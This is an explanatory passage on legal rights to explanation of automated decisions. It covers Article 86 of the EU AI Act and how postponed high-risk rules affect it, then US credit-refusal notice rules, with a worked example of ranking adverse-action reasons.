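Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. According to the text in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when an official uses a score but makes the decision herself. It applies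 only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The start date for this right could be clearer, but on paper Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, Sozialministerium (2025). In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems on the annex's list to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the right to explanation is in the ninth, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows.

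Article 86 may not be much use yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit program is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. (Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this exemption could keep many existing private systems outside Article 86 for years. Courts will have to decide whether to read it that way.

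Where the right applies, much of what it requires can be met from outside. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it and only be able to run it. New York's parole board was in that position with COMPAS. To explain the system's role, an organisation has to say who saw the score, what else they considered, and whether anybody could overrule it. These are facts about its own procedure, which inspecting the program would not reveal. To explain the main elements of the decision, it could say which facts raised or lowered the score, as long as it had tested that claim.

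### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that this duty applies no matter how complex the lender's algorithm is, so a lender that cannot identify its reasons may not use the algorithm.

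The official commentary on the regulation describes ways to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. Suppose she gets 20 points for income, 10 for debts and 12 for time in her job, and people who just qualified averaged 35, 18 and 14. She fell short by 15, 8 and 2 points, so the letter should mention her income first and then her debts.

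This method is easy to apply when a score is a sum of points. A neural network does not award separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to divide up the score, such as SHAP. The regulation requires the lender to give the reasons it actually considered. An input-output explanation can meet this requirement if the lender has tested it on the program, but a plausible story about a typical borrower cannot. Neither a design explanation nor a statement that the program believed she would default would be specific enough.

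American law requires less explanation than the CJEU suggested for CK. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The applicant in the earlier example has an income of 35 and debts of 12, and the bank requires an income of at least 40 and debts of at most 10. An American lender could lawfully write that her income was too low and her debts too high. She might earn a little more, pay off a little debt, apply again and get the same letter. A lender that followed the CJEU's suggestion would tell her the two thresholds.
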